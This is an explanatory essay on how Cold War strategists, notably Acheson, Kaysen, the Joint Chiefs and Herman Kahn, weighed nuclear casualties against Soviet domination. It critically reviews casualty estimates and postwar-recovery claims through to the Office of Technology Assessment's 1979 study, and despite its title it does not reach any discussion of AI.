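# Nuclear Casualties Against Soviet Domination: How Cold War Strategists Weighed Them, and What It Suggests About AI

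## What choice did Cold War strategists think they faced?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and between their alliances, from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Both countries had atomic bombs from 1949. By the mid-1950s both also had hydrogen bombs, and a single hydrogen bomb could destroy a large city and much of the surrounding area.

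American strategists feared nuclear war and Soviet domination above all. Domination meant Soviet control of the West, either by conquering Western Europe or by threatening nuclear attack to force one government after another to submit. Some strategists argued openly that a nation could lose tens of millions of people in a nuclear war, recover, and still be better off than under Soviet rule.

A president's policies could change the odds of nuclear war and Soviet domination, but no president could simply choose between them. Standing firm when the Soviet Union threatened an ally would make Soviet gains less likely, but it might make war more likely. Giving way might do the opposite, though many officials doubted that it would make war less likely. In his televised *Report on the Berlin Crisis*, President John F. Kennedy (1961) told Americans that the most likely path to war was "weakness and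 disunity". If he was right, firmness reduced both dangers, and there was no trade-off. The difficult cases were those in which firmness made war more likely.

### Deterrence at home and abroad

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return. It depends on what the other side believes, so a government needs both the weapons to carry out its threat and a reputation for being willing to do so. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued early on, in *The Absolute Weapon*, that atomic weapons would deter wars rather than win them, according to the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

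The simplest deterrent threat rests on assured destruction, the ability to devastate an attacker's society even after being struck first. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made such a threat in an October 1961 speech, which William Burr (2001) includes in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*. He argued that the United States had so much retaliatory power that any enemy move bringing it into play would be "an act of self-destruction". Few people doubted that the United States would retaliate for an attack on its own cities.

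The United States had also promised, through NATO, the alliance founded in 1949, to defend Western Europe and to use nuclear weapons if Soviet armies were overrunning it. Threatening nuclear war to protect allies as well as one's own territory is called extended deterrence. Such a threat is much harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own country. Once Soviet bombers and missiles could reach American cities, a president who kept the promise would bring destruction on the United States before anyone had attacked it. A Soviet leader could reasonably wonder whether any president would do that.

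One way to make the promise more believable was to reduce the losses the United States would suffer by keeping it. This was the appeal of counterforce, which means aiming nuclear weapons at military forces rather than cities. Its most ambitious form was the first strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they are used. The fewer Soviet weapons survived, the fewer Americans would die. But a country that fears a first strike has a reason to fire early. The other way was to accept the losses and convince the Soviet Union that the United States had accepted them, which raised the question of how great a loss the promise was worth.

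### Berlin, 1961

West Berlin lay 110 miles inside East Germany, a communist state under Soviet control. American, British and French troops had been in the city since the defeat of Nazi Germany, and they reached it by road, rail and air across East German territory. In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end their rights to stay in the city and to cross East Germany to reach it. He repeated the threat when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, and set a deadline of December.

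The Western allies could not hold West Berlin by ordinary military means, which left them with the threat to use nuclear weapons. In *Berlin Contingency Planning* (June 1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated that seven divisions and four wings of aircraft could reopen the road to Berlin if only East German troops stood in the way. If Soviet troops in East Germany joined in, the task would take about 50 divisions, and the allies would not have enough forces in Europe by the end of October.

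Kennedy had asked Dean Acheson, who had been secretary of state under President Truman, to study the Berlin problem. In *Report by Dean Acheson*, Acheson argued that far more than the city was at stake. Khrushchev was testing American resolve, and failing the test would put the United States' whole position in the world "in the balance". Kennedy argued similarly in public that the Soviets aimed to divide and neutralise Europe and force the United States back to its own shores. On this view, Berlin mattered because it might be the first stage of Soviet domination, which would advance as allies stopped trusting American promises and came to terms with Moscow.

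Acheson reasoned that American power to devastate the Soviet Union had not declined in the previous two years, so if Khrushchev was less afraid, he must have come to doubt that the United States would use it. Repeating the threat would not help, since he already disbelieved it. Sending a small column of troops up the road would not help either. If that failed and the United States then went to nuclear war, it would be fighting that war without ever having had the benefit of the deterrent. He thought only costly and genuine preparation could change Khrushchev's mind, and he proposed readying reserves, moving forces to Europe, planning economic sanctions and taking civil defence measures. These measures had to rest on an early, secret decision to accept nuclear war rather than give in, because a bluff, if called, would end in disaster.

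Acheson, the most forceful advocate of firmness in 1961, saw a "substantial chance" that his programme would make Khrushchev back down and a "substantial possibility" that it would lead to war. He refused to put numbers on these odds, and wrote that calling the gamble a calculated risk was self-deception because nobody could calculate it. He was therefore recommending a real risk of nuclear war to remove a risk of political defeat, without knowing the probability of either.

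Kennedy took only part of this advice. According to *The American Prospect* (1994), he favoured negotiation and encouraged an aide, Arthur Schlesinger, to write an unsigned memorandum criticising Acheson's position. In his July address he pledged to defend West Berlin. He asked Congress for $3.2 billion more for the armed forces, about half of it for non-nuclear weapons and equipment, because he wanted "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action". He also asked for $207 million for civil defence, mostly to find and stock fallout shelters.

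### What the war plan would do, and to whom

Acheson had also asked the Joint Chiefs how much of the Soviet nuclear force an American attack would destroy, what would become of American, European and Soviet society, and how much would depend on who struck first.

The Chiefs answered from the war plan then in force, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for 1962, or SIOP-62. It had taken effect in April 1961 and combined the nuclear plans of all the services into one coordinated attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The Chiefs described it to Kennedy that September in *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). An alert force of about 1,000 bombers and missiles could launch almost at once with some 1,700 weapons. With at least 14 hours to prepare, the Chiefs could launch the full force of more than 2,200 bombers and missiles, carrying nearly 3,300 weapons.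 The targets were a mix of nuclear bases, government centres and cities.

Their June report to Acheson contained these estimates of casualties:

| Population | Alert force only | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 37% | 54% |
| China | 10% | 16% |
| Soviet satellites in Eastern Europe | about 1.4 million people | about 4 million people |
| Western Europe | no figure | no figure |
| United States | no figure | no figure |

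The Chiefs gave Soviet losses only as percentages. Burr, a historian who works on declassified nuclear records, estimated that a full-force attack would have killed about 108 million of 217 million people. He published the figure on *Unredacted*, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research institute. Historians usually repeat this number, but it is half the population, and the Chiefs' 54 percent would be about 117 million. The Chiefs wrote of "casualties", which often includes the wounded, but White House staff at the time and Burr since have both read the word as deaths. Burr estimated that another 104 million people would have died in China, which would have been attacked whether or not it had entered the war.

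Even for the countries under attack, these were low estimates. The Chiefs assumed a good deal of shelter and counted the effects of fallout for only the first 72 hours, which left out people who would die of radiation in the following weeks. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the Pentagon, later disclosed that the Chiefs had given the White House a much higher figure in the same year. Burr (2023) gives it as roughly 600 million dead, and adds that the document has not been found in the archives. The National Security Archive concluded in *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) that official studies regularly underestimated the deaths.

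The larger gap is in the last two rows of the table, where the Chiefs had no numbers to answer Acheson's questions about American and European society. They wrote that Western Europe might suffer little damage if the Soviet Union hoped to capture it intact, but would otherwise suffer much as the United States did. They knew of no recent study of the United States that everyone accepted, so they relied on what they took to be the consensus of earlier ones. This was that the country would be seriously damaged, with "many millions" of casualties, but would survive as an organised nation and would "ultimately" prevail, whereas the Soviet Union would not.

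A secret American government body, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, did estimate each year what each side would lose in a nuclear war. The National Security Archive describes its work in *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War*. In its 1958 report, which Burr summarises, the subcommittee imagined a Soviet attack in 1961 that killed 50 million of 179 million Americans. It still judged that the balance of strength afterwards would favour the United States. The Chiefs' confident sentence about prevailing therefore had a precedent, but Acheson received it without the casualty estimate he needed to judge what the promise to Berlin was worth.

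Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Kennedy's staff, criticized this planning in the White House memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (September 1961). He observed that planners customarily left out the damage to the United States and its allies, although they expected at least 16 million American casualties. He also criticized their use of the word "prevail." By their logic, if the United States lost 30 percent of its people and the communist countries lost 60 percent, the United States had "somehow or other" won the war.

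Kaysen asked whether a president would really order SIOP-62 if Soviet forces threw back three Western divisions on the road to Berlin. He thought the attack would be far out of proportion to the defeat and certain to bring retaliation against American and European cities. His alternative was a small first strike. About 55 bombers would fly in low to attack the Soviet Union's long-range bomber bases and its few intercontinental missile sites, and about 41 would reach their targets. Soviet deaths might stay below a million. The United States would keep most of its force in reserve and threaten Soviet cities with it to deter retaliation.

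This was the least destructive plan anyone had put before Kennedy, but Kaysen acknowledged that it was still dangerous. Some Soviet weapons might survive, and even a few megatons landing on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people, because so many Americans lived in places like New York and Chicago.

The Chiefs doubted that restraint would achieve much. They told Kennedy that they had designed SIOP-62 "for execution as a whole" and that holding part of it back would carry grave risks. Many millions would die even if cities were spared, because fallout spreads and many military targets were near towns. The Soviets might not notice the difference. The Chiefs also believed that if the United States struck first, it would suffer greatly but "clearly would prevail", whereas if it waited, the result would depend on how much warning it had and how quickly it acted. Kennedy asked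 whether the military could leave out cities, China or Eastern Europe, and whether a limited first strike was feasible. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Chiefs, defended the existing plan in October, and Burr concludes that Kennedy had no military alternative to the massive attack.

He never had to use it. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in August, and on 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Brodie later took the crisis as further evidence that Soviet leaders were reluctant to push too hard and understood as well as Americans did what general war would mean. Brodie may be right, but we can infer little about how likely war had been from the fact that the crisis ended peacefully.

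Acheson, Kaysen and the Chiefs weighed the choice in secret, while others did so in print. Most of those who published had links to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that studied strategy for the US Air Force. RAND employed economists, mathematicians and physicists, few of whom had ever commanded troops. They analysed nuclear war by comparing forces, costs and expected deaths under different policies. Brodie was among the first of these civilian strategists. Herman Kahn, a physicist and the most notorious of them, published a table that listed numbers of American dead beside the years the economy would need to recover.

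## How did Herman Kahn conclude that a nation could lose tens of millions and recover?

The table appears in Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which grew out of lectures he had given the year before. Many Americans then believed that a nuclear war would end the human race, an idea dramatised in Nevil Shute's best-selling novel *On the Beach*, according to the Hoover Institution's account of Kahn's book. Kahn thought this belief was false and harmful. If every nuclear war meant annihilation, no preparation would help, and a country facing Soviet demands could only give way or hope that its threats worked.

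Kahn argued that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others and that a government could influence which kind it suffered. He also argued that a country able to survive a war was less likely to have to choose between fighting one and surrendering. He presented his argument as a way to avoid both.

### Tragic but distinguishable

Kahn titled his table "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states". The first two columns below are his. The third shows the dead as a share of the roughly 180 million Americans alive in 1960.

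| Dead | Economic recuperation | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year | 1% |
| 5 million | 2 years | 3% |
| 10 million | 5 years | 6% |
| 20 million | 10 years | 11% |
| 40 million | 20 years | 22% |
| 80 million | 50 years | 44% |
| 160 million | 100 years | 89% |

Strategists used "recuperation" to mean the economy's return to its pre-war level. Beneath the figures, Kahn asked, "Will the survivors envy the dead?" He thought they would not. He expected far more human tragedy after the war than before it, but believed that most survivors and their descendants could still lead normal and happy lives.

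Kahn wanted officials to see different death tolls as "distinguishable". John Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts from Kahn's books, notes Kahn's remark that in the early 1950s the public could hardly tell the difference between 2 million deaths and 100 million. Kahn argued that if neglect raised a war's death toll from 40 million to 80 million, the country would have suffered an additional and unnecessary disaster almost as great as the original one.

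The table's figures are too regular to have been calculated. Up to the row for 40 million dead, it allows about one year of recuperation for every two million deaths, and after that one year for every 1.6 million. Deaths alone also could not determine how long recovery would take. An attack on bomber bases might kill millions of people through fallout but leave most factories standing, while an attack on evacuated cities might kill few people but destroy most factories. The table illustrates scale, and the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

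### Two Americas

Most of that evidence came from a RAND study of civil defence, which means shelters, evacuation and stockpiles that protect the population and help it recover. Kahn led a team of about 20 specialists, who worked for an average of four months each, and RAND paid for the study with its own money. The team began work on RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) believing that such measures, if they worked, might give the United States a reasonable chance of surviving a war as a nation and might also leave it freer to act abroad in peacetime.

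Kahn presented the results to Congress in June 1959, in testimony and a written statement included in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearing record, *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). He wrote that, with reasonable preparations, the economy could regain about half its pre-war level within a year and all of it in 5 to 15 years. Output per person would probably not fall below the level of the 1930s, except perhaps in the first year. Moderate civil defence and reasonable military programmes should protect half the population against a surprise attack in the 1960s with high confidence, a quarter with medium confidence and the last quarter with low confidence.

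To estimate how long rebuilding would take, the team divided the country into an "A country", made up of the 50 to 100 largest cities, and a "B country", made up of everything else. The B country had well over 100 million people and a great deal of wealth. The team estimated that if an attack completely destroyed the A country, the B country could survive and rebuild the cities in about ten years.

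Kahn knew that many people would find this misleading because they thought of a society as a body, which dies when it loses a vital organ even if most of its cells live on for a while. He compared the A and B countries to trading partners. Before 1914, he recalled, many experts had predicted that wars would have to be short because nations could not live without international trade. The First World War proved them wrong, and he expected the B country to manage without the A country in the same way.

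Kahn's conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with trade, which could fail even if the count of surviving people and factories were correct. The B country might lack a few products that only the big cities made, or the banks and head offices through which its towns did business with one another. Kahn did not claim to have ruled this out. "We have no faith in that calculation," he told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, because nobody knew how to make it. He said it was the best his team could do, but he could not say whether it was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

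Near the end of his testimony, Kahn made a more damaging admission. His team had studied the effects of an attack one at a time, and had never looked at what would happen if they all came together, as they would in any real war. He said that the country could handle the radioactivity if fallout were the only problem, given the right preparations. If an attack only destroyed the evacuated cities, the survivors could rebuild them. If it only killed a third of the population, the other two-thirds would bury their dead, mourn and carry on. He believed, "moderately strongly", that the combined effects would not be decisive in an attack of the size before the committee, but he was certain that they would matter a great deal in a much larger one.

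*The Atom Facts of Attack*, in *Time*, reports that the committee's hypothetical enemy dropped 263 bombs with a combined yield of 1,446 megatons on 70 cities and 154 military bases. Civil defence officials estimated that the attack would kill 23 million Americans outright and fatally injure nearly 26 million more. The secret 1958 estimate was similar, at 50 million American dead, but Burr reports that it assumed a heavier attack of 553 weapons and more than 2,000 megatons. Kahn answered that much more than half the population and more than half the nation's wealth would survive.

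In his table, Kahn estimated that a country with 49 million dead would need more than 20 years to recover, but in his statement to Congress he expected recovery to take 5 to 15 years. The two estimates agree only if shelters and evacuation have first reduced the dead to between 10 and 30 million. The shorter estimate therefore applied to a country that had adopted Kahn's programme, which the United States had not done.

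### The Soviet precedent

Kahn also cited the Soviet Union's recovery from the Second World War. He told Congress that the country had lost about a tenth of its people and, by its own claim, about a third of its wealth, and had recovered by 1951. In the book he added that the Germans had occupied territory containing about 40 percent of the Soviet population and industry, as Wohlstetter notes. The 20 million American deaths in the fourth row of the table would have been 11 percent of the population, so a large industrial country had recently survived a loss of that scale, at least by the share of its people killed.

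This is good evidence that a society can absorb enormous losses without collapsing, but much weaker evidence about nuclear war. The Soviet Union suffered its losses over four years, while its government kept working and could supply the front from an unoccupied interior. The United States would have lost as many people in days or weeks, along with its largest cities, and its government would then have had to feed the survivors from contaminated land.

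Kahn said Soviet leaders knew from the war with Hitler that accepting terrible damage could be better than surrendering. They would not be glad to go through it again, but they might be willing to. If they could evacuate their cities before an American attack, they might expect to suffer less than they had in that war. He concluded that Americans should not assume fear of damage would always restrain Soviet leaders.

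### Food, fallout and birth defects

The radioactive substance that worried people most in 1959 was strontium-90, a long-lived product of nuclear explosions. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk, and collects in human bones because the body treats it much like calcium. By peacetime standards, a large attack would have made much of the country's food unfit to eat.

Kahn responded by changing the standards. He suggested that survivors sort their food into four grades. Grade A food would be clean enough to keep children's bones at or below 50 to 100 strontium units, a measure of strontium-90 relative to calcium, and would be reserved for children and pregnant women. Grade B food would be about ten times as contaminated, and expensive but available to everyone. Grade C would be ten times as contaminated as B, and cheap. Grade D would be ten times as contaminated as C, and would go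 only to people over 40 or 50. Kahn reasoned that bone cancer takes 20 or 30 years to develop, so most people that age would die of other causes first.

Kahn estimated that an adult who lived on C food would receive about 20 roentgens of radiation a year in the bones and would probably lose less than a year of life. Neither he nor anyone else had tested such a diet on a population. He wanted the government to set and print its post-war standards in peacetime, because after an attack people would suspect officials of declaring food safe only because there was no other food.

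Recovery depended on whether people would eat contaminated food. Kahn described a conversation with a senior official of the Atomic Energy Commission, who asked how much more the B food would cost than the C food. Kahn guessed 5 or 10 cents a quart, while the official thought the difference would be at least $50. Kahn acknowledged that if people refused food with even a microcurie or so of strontium-90 per kilogram of calcium, a tenth of the level in his C grade, the country would not recover quickly, because the labour he had counted on for rebuilding would have to go into finding clean food. His conclusion therefore depended as much on a guess about how frightened parents would behave as on anything his team had calculated about factories.

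Kahn also thought the country had been lucky. Before the weapons tests of the 1950s, a scientist would probably have overestimated how much strontium reached human bones, and a cautious one might have predicted a problem a hundred times worse than the real one. Had it been that bad, people would be discussing whether to abandon farming, or the country, rather than grades of food. He told the committee that no law of nature guaranteed survival and that it was frightening to depend on theory, since even bridges occasionally fall down.

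Radiation also damages genes, and children born long after the war would inherit the damage. Kahn did not deny that this might go on for a thousand years, or for 10,000 in the case of carbon-14, but he argued that the added burden on any one generation would be only a fraction of the normal burden of birth defects. If the same harm fell within 20 years, he said, a country would be much less willing to risk war, and it could not face the harm from a really big war at all. In the book he used this reasoning to suggest that American leaders might accept a high risk that one more child in every hundred would be born deformed if the alternative was giving up Europe to the Soviet Union.

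Spreading the damage over many generations makes it easier for a society to bear but does not reduce the number of people harmed. A small increase in each generation's burden could, over thousands of years, harm a very large number of children. Kahn was asking whether the nation could carry on, so the yearly burden was the right figure for his purpose. Judging whether the war would be worth the harm it caused also requires considering the total.

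### Three kinds of deterrence

Survival mattered to Kahn partly because it strengthened American threats. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), he distinguished and numbered three things a country might want to deter.

Type I deterrence prevents a direct attack on the United States. It depends on the forces that would survive a Soviet first strike, so Kahn thought civil defence would affect it only marginally.

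Type II deterrence, also known as extended deterrence, prevents extreme provocations short of a direct attack on the United States, such as an invasion of Western Europe. The United States would strike first and the Soviet Union would retaliate with a damaged force, so the threat depends on whether Americans think they could survive the retaliation. Kahn cited 1914 and 1939, when Britain declared war on Germany without having been attacked itself. He argued that if Britain had been unable to declare war, it would have had to let Germany do as it liked.

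Type III deterrence covers lesser provocations, which a country can discourage by making them unprofitable, either through a limited military response or through rearmament. In an extract from the same work, written before the crisis of 1961, Kahn imagined new Soviet pressure on Berlin. He thought the United States might lose the city and still make the Soviet Union regret taking it, by raising its defence budget to $100 billion a year or so and drawing its allies closer together. He feared that Americans did not realise they had this leverage.

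Kahn had less faith in the threat of nuclear war over Berlin. If the United States could do nothing except destroy the Soviet Union and be destroyed in return, he argued, its diplomats would hint at "something very violent" but be afraid to explain what they meant, because no explanation would be believable. Once the country was unwilling to accept a Soviet counter-blow under any provocation, it had in effect abandoned its allies and signed a non-aggression treaty with Moscow, with almost 200 million Americans as hostages to guarantee it. Kahn told Congress that the United States would still fight for Europe in 1959, but he thought that under its existing programmes a time would come when it would not.

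The principle behind this was that a country will not knowingly choose suicide while it has any hope of life, so nobody will believe a threat that amounts to suicide. Kahn took the opposite view to its limit by imagining a Doomsday Machine that would automatically destroy all human life if the Soviet Union crossed a forbidden line. Wohlstetter writes that Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine would do very well on the first few, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it, and if it failed to deter, everyone would die. He also described a variant called the Homicide Pact Machine to argue that a policy relying only on mutual destruction had some of the same defects. Allies would find such a threat too dangerous if they believed it and useless if they did not.

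Kahn's rule that a threat must be survivable is a little too strong. He acknowledged that an enemy could never rule out the United States using its weapons by accident, irresponsibly or in desperation. Even a small chance of a suicidal response may deter a cautious government quite well, so a threat can have some effect even if carrying it out would be irrational. Kahn would reply that such deterrence is unreliable and works worst when the provocation is ambiguous, as over Berlin. That is a fair objection to depending on it. Being able to survive a war would still make a country's threats more credible, but how credible they already are without shelters remains an open question.

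### How many dead for Europe?

If the threat to defend Europe depends on the losses Americans would accept, we need to know how large those losses could be, and Kahn tried to find out by asking American acquaintances. He had them suppose that the Soviet Union had attacked Western Europe and that the United States had promised to respond with nuclear weapons. He then asked how many Americans would have to die in the Soviet reply before the United States should break its promise.

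Kahn reported that people often began by insisting that the country would keep its word whatever the consequences. After about a quarter of an hour of discussion, most settled on a figure between 10 and 60 million dead, usually near the top of that range. Sixty million was about a third of the population.

Kahn's questioning was too informal to serve as a useful survey. He did not say how many people he had asked or how he had chosen them, and a RAND strategist's acquaintances were hardly typical Americans. They answered after discussing the matter with Kahn, who was persuasive and had strong views on it. Their answers clustered near a third of the population, which suggests that some of them chose a round fraction because they had no real basis for a number. The question was also hypothetical, and a president with real cities to lose might accept far fewer casualties than they did, or might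 accept more out of anger or confusion.

The answers do show that some educated Americans, when pressed, would accept tens of millions of deaths but would also admit that there was a limit. Kahn needed both points, because the promise to Europe would have been a bluff if every respondent had said zero, and shelters would have added nothing to it if no one had set a limit. The figures cannot support a more precise conclusion, and certainly not a threshold for policy.

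When Kahn asked Europeans how many deaths the Americans would accept on their behalf, their estimates ranged from only 2 to 20 million. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that this gap could be disastrous, because the United States might have both the will and the means to defend Europe while Europeans did not believe it. Deterrence depended most on what the Russians would estimate. Kahn had "no feeling at all" for that number, though he thought it might be very high.

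### From 80 million dead to 20 million

If a shelter programme reduced American deaths in a particular war from 80 million to 20 million, then by Kahn's table the economy would regain its prewar level in 10 years instead of 50. About 160 million Americans would be alive after the war instead of 100 million. Even someone who rejects the rest of Kahn's argument might want the programme just to save those 60 million people, as insurance against a war that nobody had chosen.

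Comparing the same numbers with the answers he had collected shows the effect on bargaining. Eighty million dead is more than any of the Americans he asked would usually accept, so a president who expected such losses would probably abandon Europe, and a Soviet leader could plan on it. Twenty million is near the lower end of the American range, and a president who expected it might fight. *Its only 20 million killed …* (2004), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, quotes a passage in which Kahn made a similar comparison, as an example of a "strange fascination" with the figure of 20 million among advocates of nuclear war-fighting. Kahn wrote that if military and civil defence measures kept casualties to between 2 and 20 million rather than 50 to 100 million, the Russians might have to act cautiously instead of feeling that they had "an almost completely free hand".

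A programme on this scale would have cost more than the one he proposed. Kahn asked for about $500 million in *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958). Most of it would have gone on radiation meters, the use of existing buildings as fallout shelters, and preparations for evacuation, with less than $200 million for research and design. He thought inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives, fewer than the 60 million in the example. The Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1959) reported other testimony from the same hearings that group shelters costing $5 billion to $20 billion could hold deaths to 6 million in a population of 200 million.

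Even a successful programme might have changed less abroad than at home. Twenty million dead was the top of the range that Europeans had given Kahn, so most of those he asked would still have doubted that the Americans would come. Kahn also conceded that Type II deterrence worked in both directions, since the Soviet Union would be bolder too if it could shelter or evacuate its people. His example was Hungary in 1956, when the United States stayed out while Soviet troops crushed a revolt. He thought that if the United States had intervened, Soviet leaders might have decided that attacking it was less risky than waiting for the fighting to spread.

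Civil defence could itself provoke the war it was meant to help people survive. Kahn proposed that in a grave crisis the United States might evacuate its cities to show that it was serious, but a Soviet general could see an evacuation as the last step before an American first strike. Kahn wrote that such manoeuvres would strain Type I deterrence, and he warned against making the enemy so anxious that he would prefer "a fearful end" to "an endless fear". To reduce this danger, he proposed protecting American bombers and missiles well enough that a Soviet first strike would achieve little. He told Congress that the ability to survive a war made war much less likely. That is true only if the fear this ability creates in Moscow leads to caution rather than haste, and Kahn had no way to measure which was more likely.

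By 1965 Kahn had become much less worried about a deliberate Soviet attack. *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense* (Brown, Gastil and colleagues, 1965), which he co-wrote, judged the threat of a planned, large-scale attack "very small indeed". It described the Soviet Union as an adversary that avoided large risks, and recommended preparing mainly for small or disorganised attacks growing out of a crisis, which were the cheapest to prepare for. But a cautious Soviet Union might have left Western Europe alone even if America had no shelters, which weakened the case for shelters as a bargaining tool.

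### An alternative to peace

At the 1959 hearings, Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman, asked Kahn whether he was comparing the world after a nuclear war with the world a country might have to accept to avoid one, and whether the second might be worse. Kahn replied that this was part of what he had been saying.

Kahn explained his reasoning with the example of the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Critics soon said that Hitler had been bluffing, but Kahn thought he had been prepared to fight, and that an American president might one day face a similar opponent. A country in that position would have to concede whatever its opponent demanded unless it had what Kahn called an "alternative to peace".

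Kahn ruled out preventive war, and he wanted the United States to look so hard to blackmail that Soviet leaders would find agreements more attractive than threats. He considered total disarmament unrealistic because any nuclear power could hide hundreds of bombs. He also doubted that the world could survive several decades of an uncontrolled arms race, and thought both sides had a strong common interest in limiting it. One chapter of *On Thermonuclear War* is called "Neither Oblivion nor Surrender", and he said the book's purpose was "avoiding disaster and buying time". In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), from which the Hudson Institute has published an extract, he warned against both pressure towards preventive war and "undue accommodation".

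This position is coherent, but it still requires the comparison that Hosmer had noticed. A threat to fight for Europe would restrain the Soviet Union only if the United States might carry it out, and carrying it out would make sense only if the result was better than giving way. Kahn hoped that if the United States was ready to accept the losses of a war, it would never have to suffer them. He still had to argue that those losses were worth accepting, and he described them in far more detail than the losses that surrender would bring.

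Kahn did not expect the argument to hold indefinitely. At the hearings he mentioned a statement by 52 Nobel laureates that nations must renounce force or cease to exist. He called it extreme as a description of 1959, but said a war in 2000, or even in 1975, might be almost as cataclysmic as they feared. Friends had told him to stop saying that people could survive a nuclear war, since he would be out of date in 10 or 20 years. He answered that the country had to get through the 1960s first. He told the committee that nobody knew whether the country could get through a war 30 years later, even if it spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing.

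## Was the claim of recovery sound?

Kahn based the claim of recovery mainly on one RAND study and the example of the Soviet Union after 1945. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who also wrote for RAND, looked at a wider range of disasters and reached a similar view. In *Economic Recovery* (1965) he compared the resources that would survive a nuclear war with what the survivors would need. He expected a period of privation, but saw no reason in the historical record for pessimism about eventual recovery.

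### Past disasters

Hirshleifer's best-known examples were the recent recoveries of Germany and Japan. In *Disaster and Recovery*, an encyclopedia article, he noted that both were considerable economic powers again within ten years of their defeat. A decade later they had overtaken some of the victors in important respects. He quoted the nineteenth-century economist John Stuart Mill, who had remarked on how quickly countries recover from earthquakes, floods and invading armies. Mill's explanation was that people use up and replace most of a country's wealth every few years anyway. If they still have their skills, land and sturdier buildings, they can soon replace what an army has burned.

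American officials who surveyed bombed Germany in 1945 also found people surprisingly resilient. Morale fell, but Germans kept working efficiently as long as they had the physical means. The historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi writes that later disaster researchers took comfort from the bombing surveys.

Hirshleifer (1966) also wrote a RAND memorandum on a much deadlier case, the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. European society survived the plague, even though it killed perhaps a third of the people of Western Europe, about the share that some of Kahn's acquaintances had been willing to lose to keep the promise to NATO.

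Neither case is much like a nuclear attack on cities. Bombing wrecked German factories and houses but left most workers alive, and the occupying powers brought in food. The plague killed workers but left their fields, tools and houses intact. A nuclear attack would destroy people and equipment together, within days, and might leave no rich country able to help. Mill himself expected rapid recovery only if the population had not been killed or starved.

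Hirshleifer understood much of this. In *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* he argued that the social and political consequences of heavy bombing might well outweigh the material ones, because survivors might leave useful resources idle or misuse them. Hiroshima and Hamburg had a functioning nation to support them, and he seriously doubted that bombed cities would have one after an attack with 100 hydrogen bombs. In his 1963 survey of past disasters, he found societies that collapsed without much visible destruction. He attributed these collapses to threats to property and the disruption of money, in a passage that the blogger DBx (2021) reproduces in *quotation of the day 3756*. His optimism about rebuilding therefore depended on people still being able to own things, trade and get paid.

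### The Office of Technology Assessment's four attacks

In the late 1970s the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a nonpartisan research office of Congress, what a nuclear war would do to civilians. OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) examined four attacks of increasing size. The table gives its estimates of deaths from direct effects, mainly blast and fallout. The percentages come from studies by the Defense Department and other agencies.

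| Attack | Deaths if people stay where they are | Deaths if cities evacuate |
|---|---|---|
| One city, Detroit or Leningrad | 220,000 to 2.5 million | no figure |
| American oil refineries, with 10 missiles | about 5 million | no figure |
| American nuclear forces | under 1% to 11% of the population | 5% to 7% |
| American military and economic targets, with much of the Soviet arsenal | 35% to 77% | 10% to 43% |

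The ranges are wide because the estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. OTA explained that the 35 percent figure assumed a Soviet force on ordinary alert and nine out of ten Americans in shelters. The 77 percent figure assumed a fully prepared Soviet force, no shelters, and weapons that all exploded at ground level, which creates the most fallout. Applied to the 1970 census population, these percentages give a range of about 70 million to nearly 160 million dead.

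Kahn was right that shelter and evacuation could, in theory, save tens of millions of lives, but OTA was less sure they would in practice. Officials could not predict which places would be safe, and people who survived in shelters would then need food, water, medicine, sanitation and protection from one another until production resumed.

OTA was fairly optimistic about recovery from an attack on nuclear forces alone. Such an attack might kill as many as 20 million people, but nations have endured wars and epidemics on that scale. Because most factories would be spared, OTA judged that the economy's ability to sustain itself "would not be at issue". The main task would be to end the disruption rather than to rebuild.

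OTA thought that recovery from the large attack, by contrast, would depend on whether the survivors could organise themselves. Enough people and equipment would probably survive, since even a few million people can run a reasonably modern economy in favourable conditions. Apart from medicines, no essential supplies would be desperately short at first.

An industrial economy relies on people doing specialised work and exchanging the results, which requires several things that a government normally provides. Workers will not leave home if they expect looters to empty it, and they need payment that others will accept. Barter is inefficient, and a ration system needs a stronger government than the United States would probably have left. Officials would want to count the surviving stocks, but owners would hide them for fear of confiscation. Nobody would repair a factory without knowing who owned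 it.

OTA described a race in which the survivors had to raise production enough to cover both consumption and wear before their stocks ran out. If they failed, consumption would fall to the level of production, which would probably depress production further, and the economy would spiral downwards. OTA thought the decline might stop only at "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages".

OTA concluded that the surviving nation would be far weaker than one would expect from counting its people and wealth, and that conditions would get worse before they got better. This directly challenges Kahn's expectation that the towns and farmland of his B country could rebuild the big cities.

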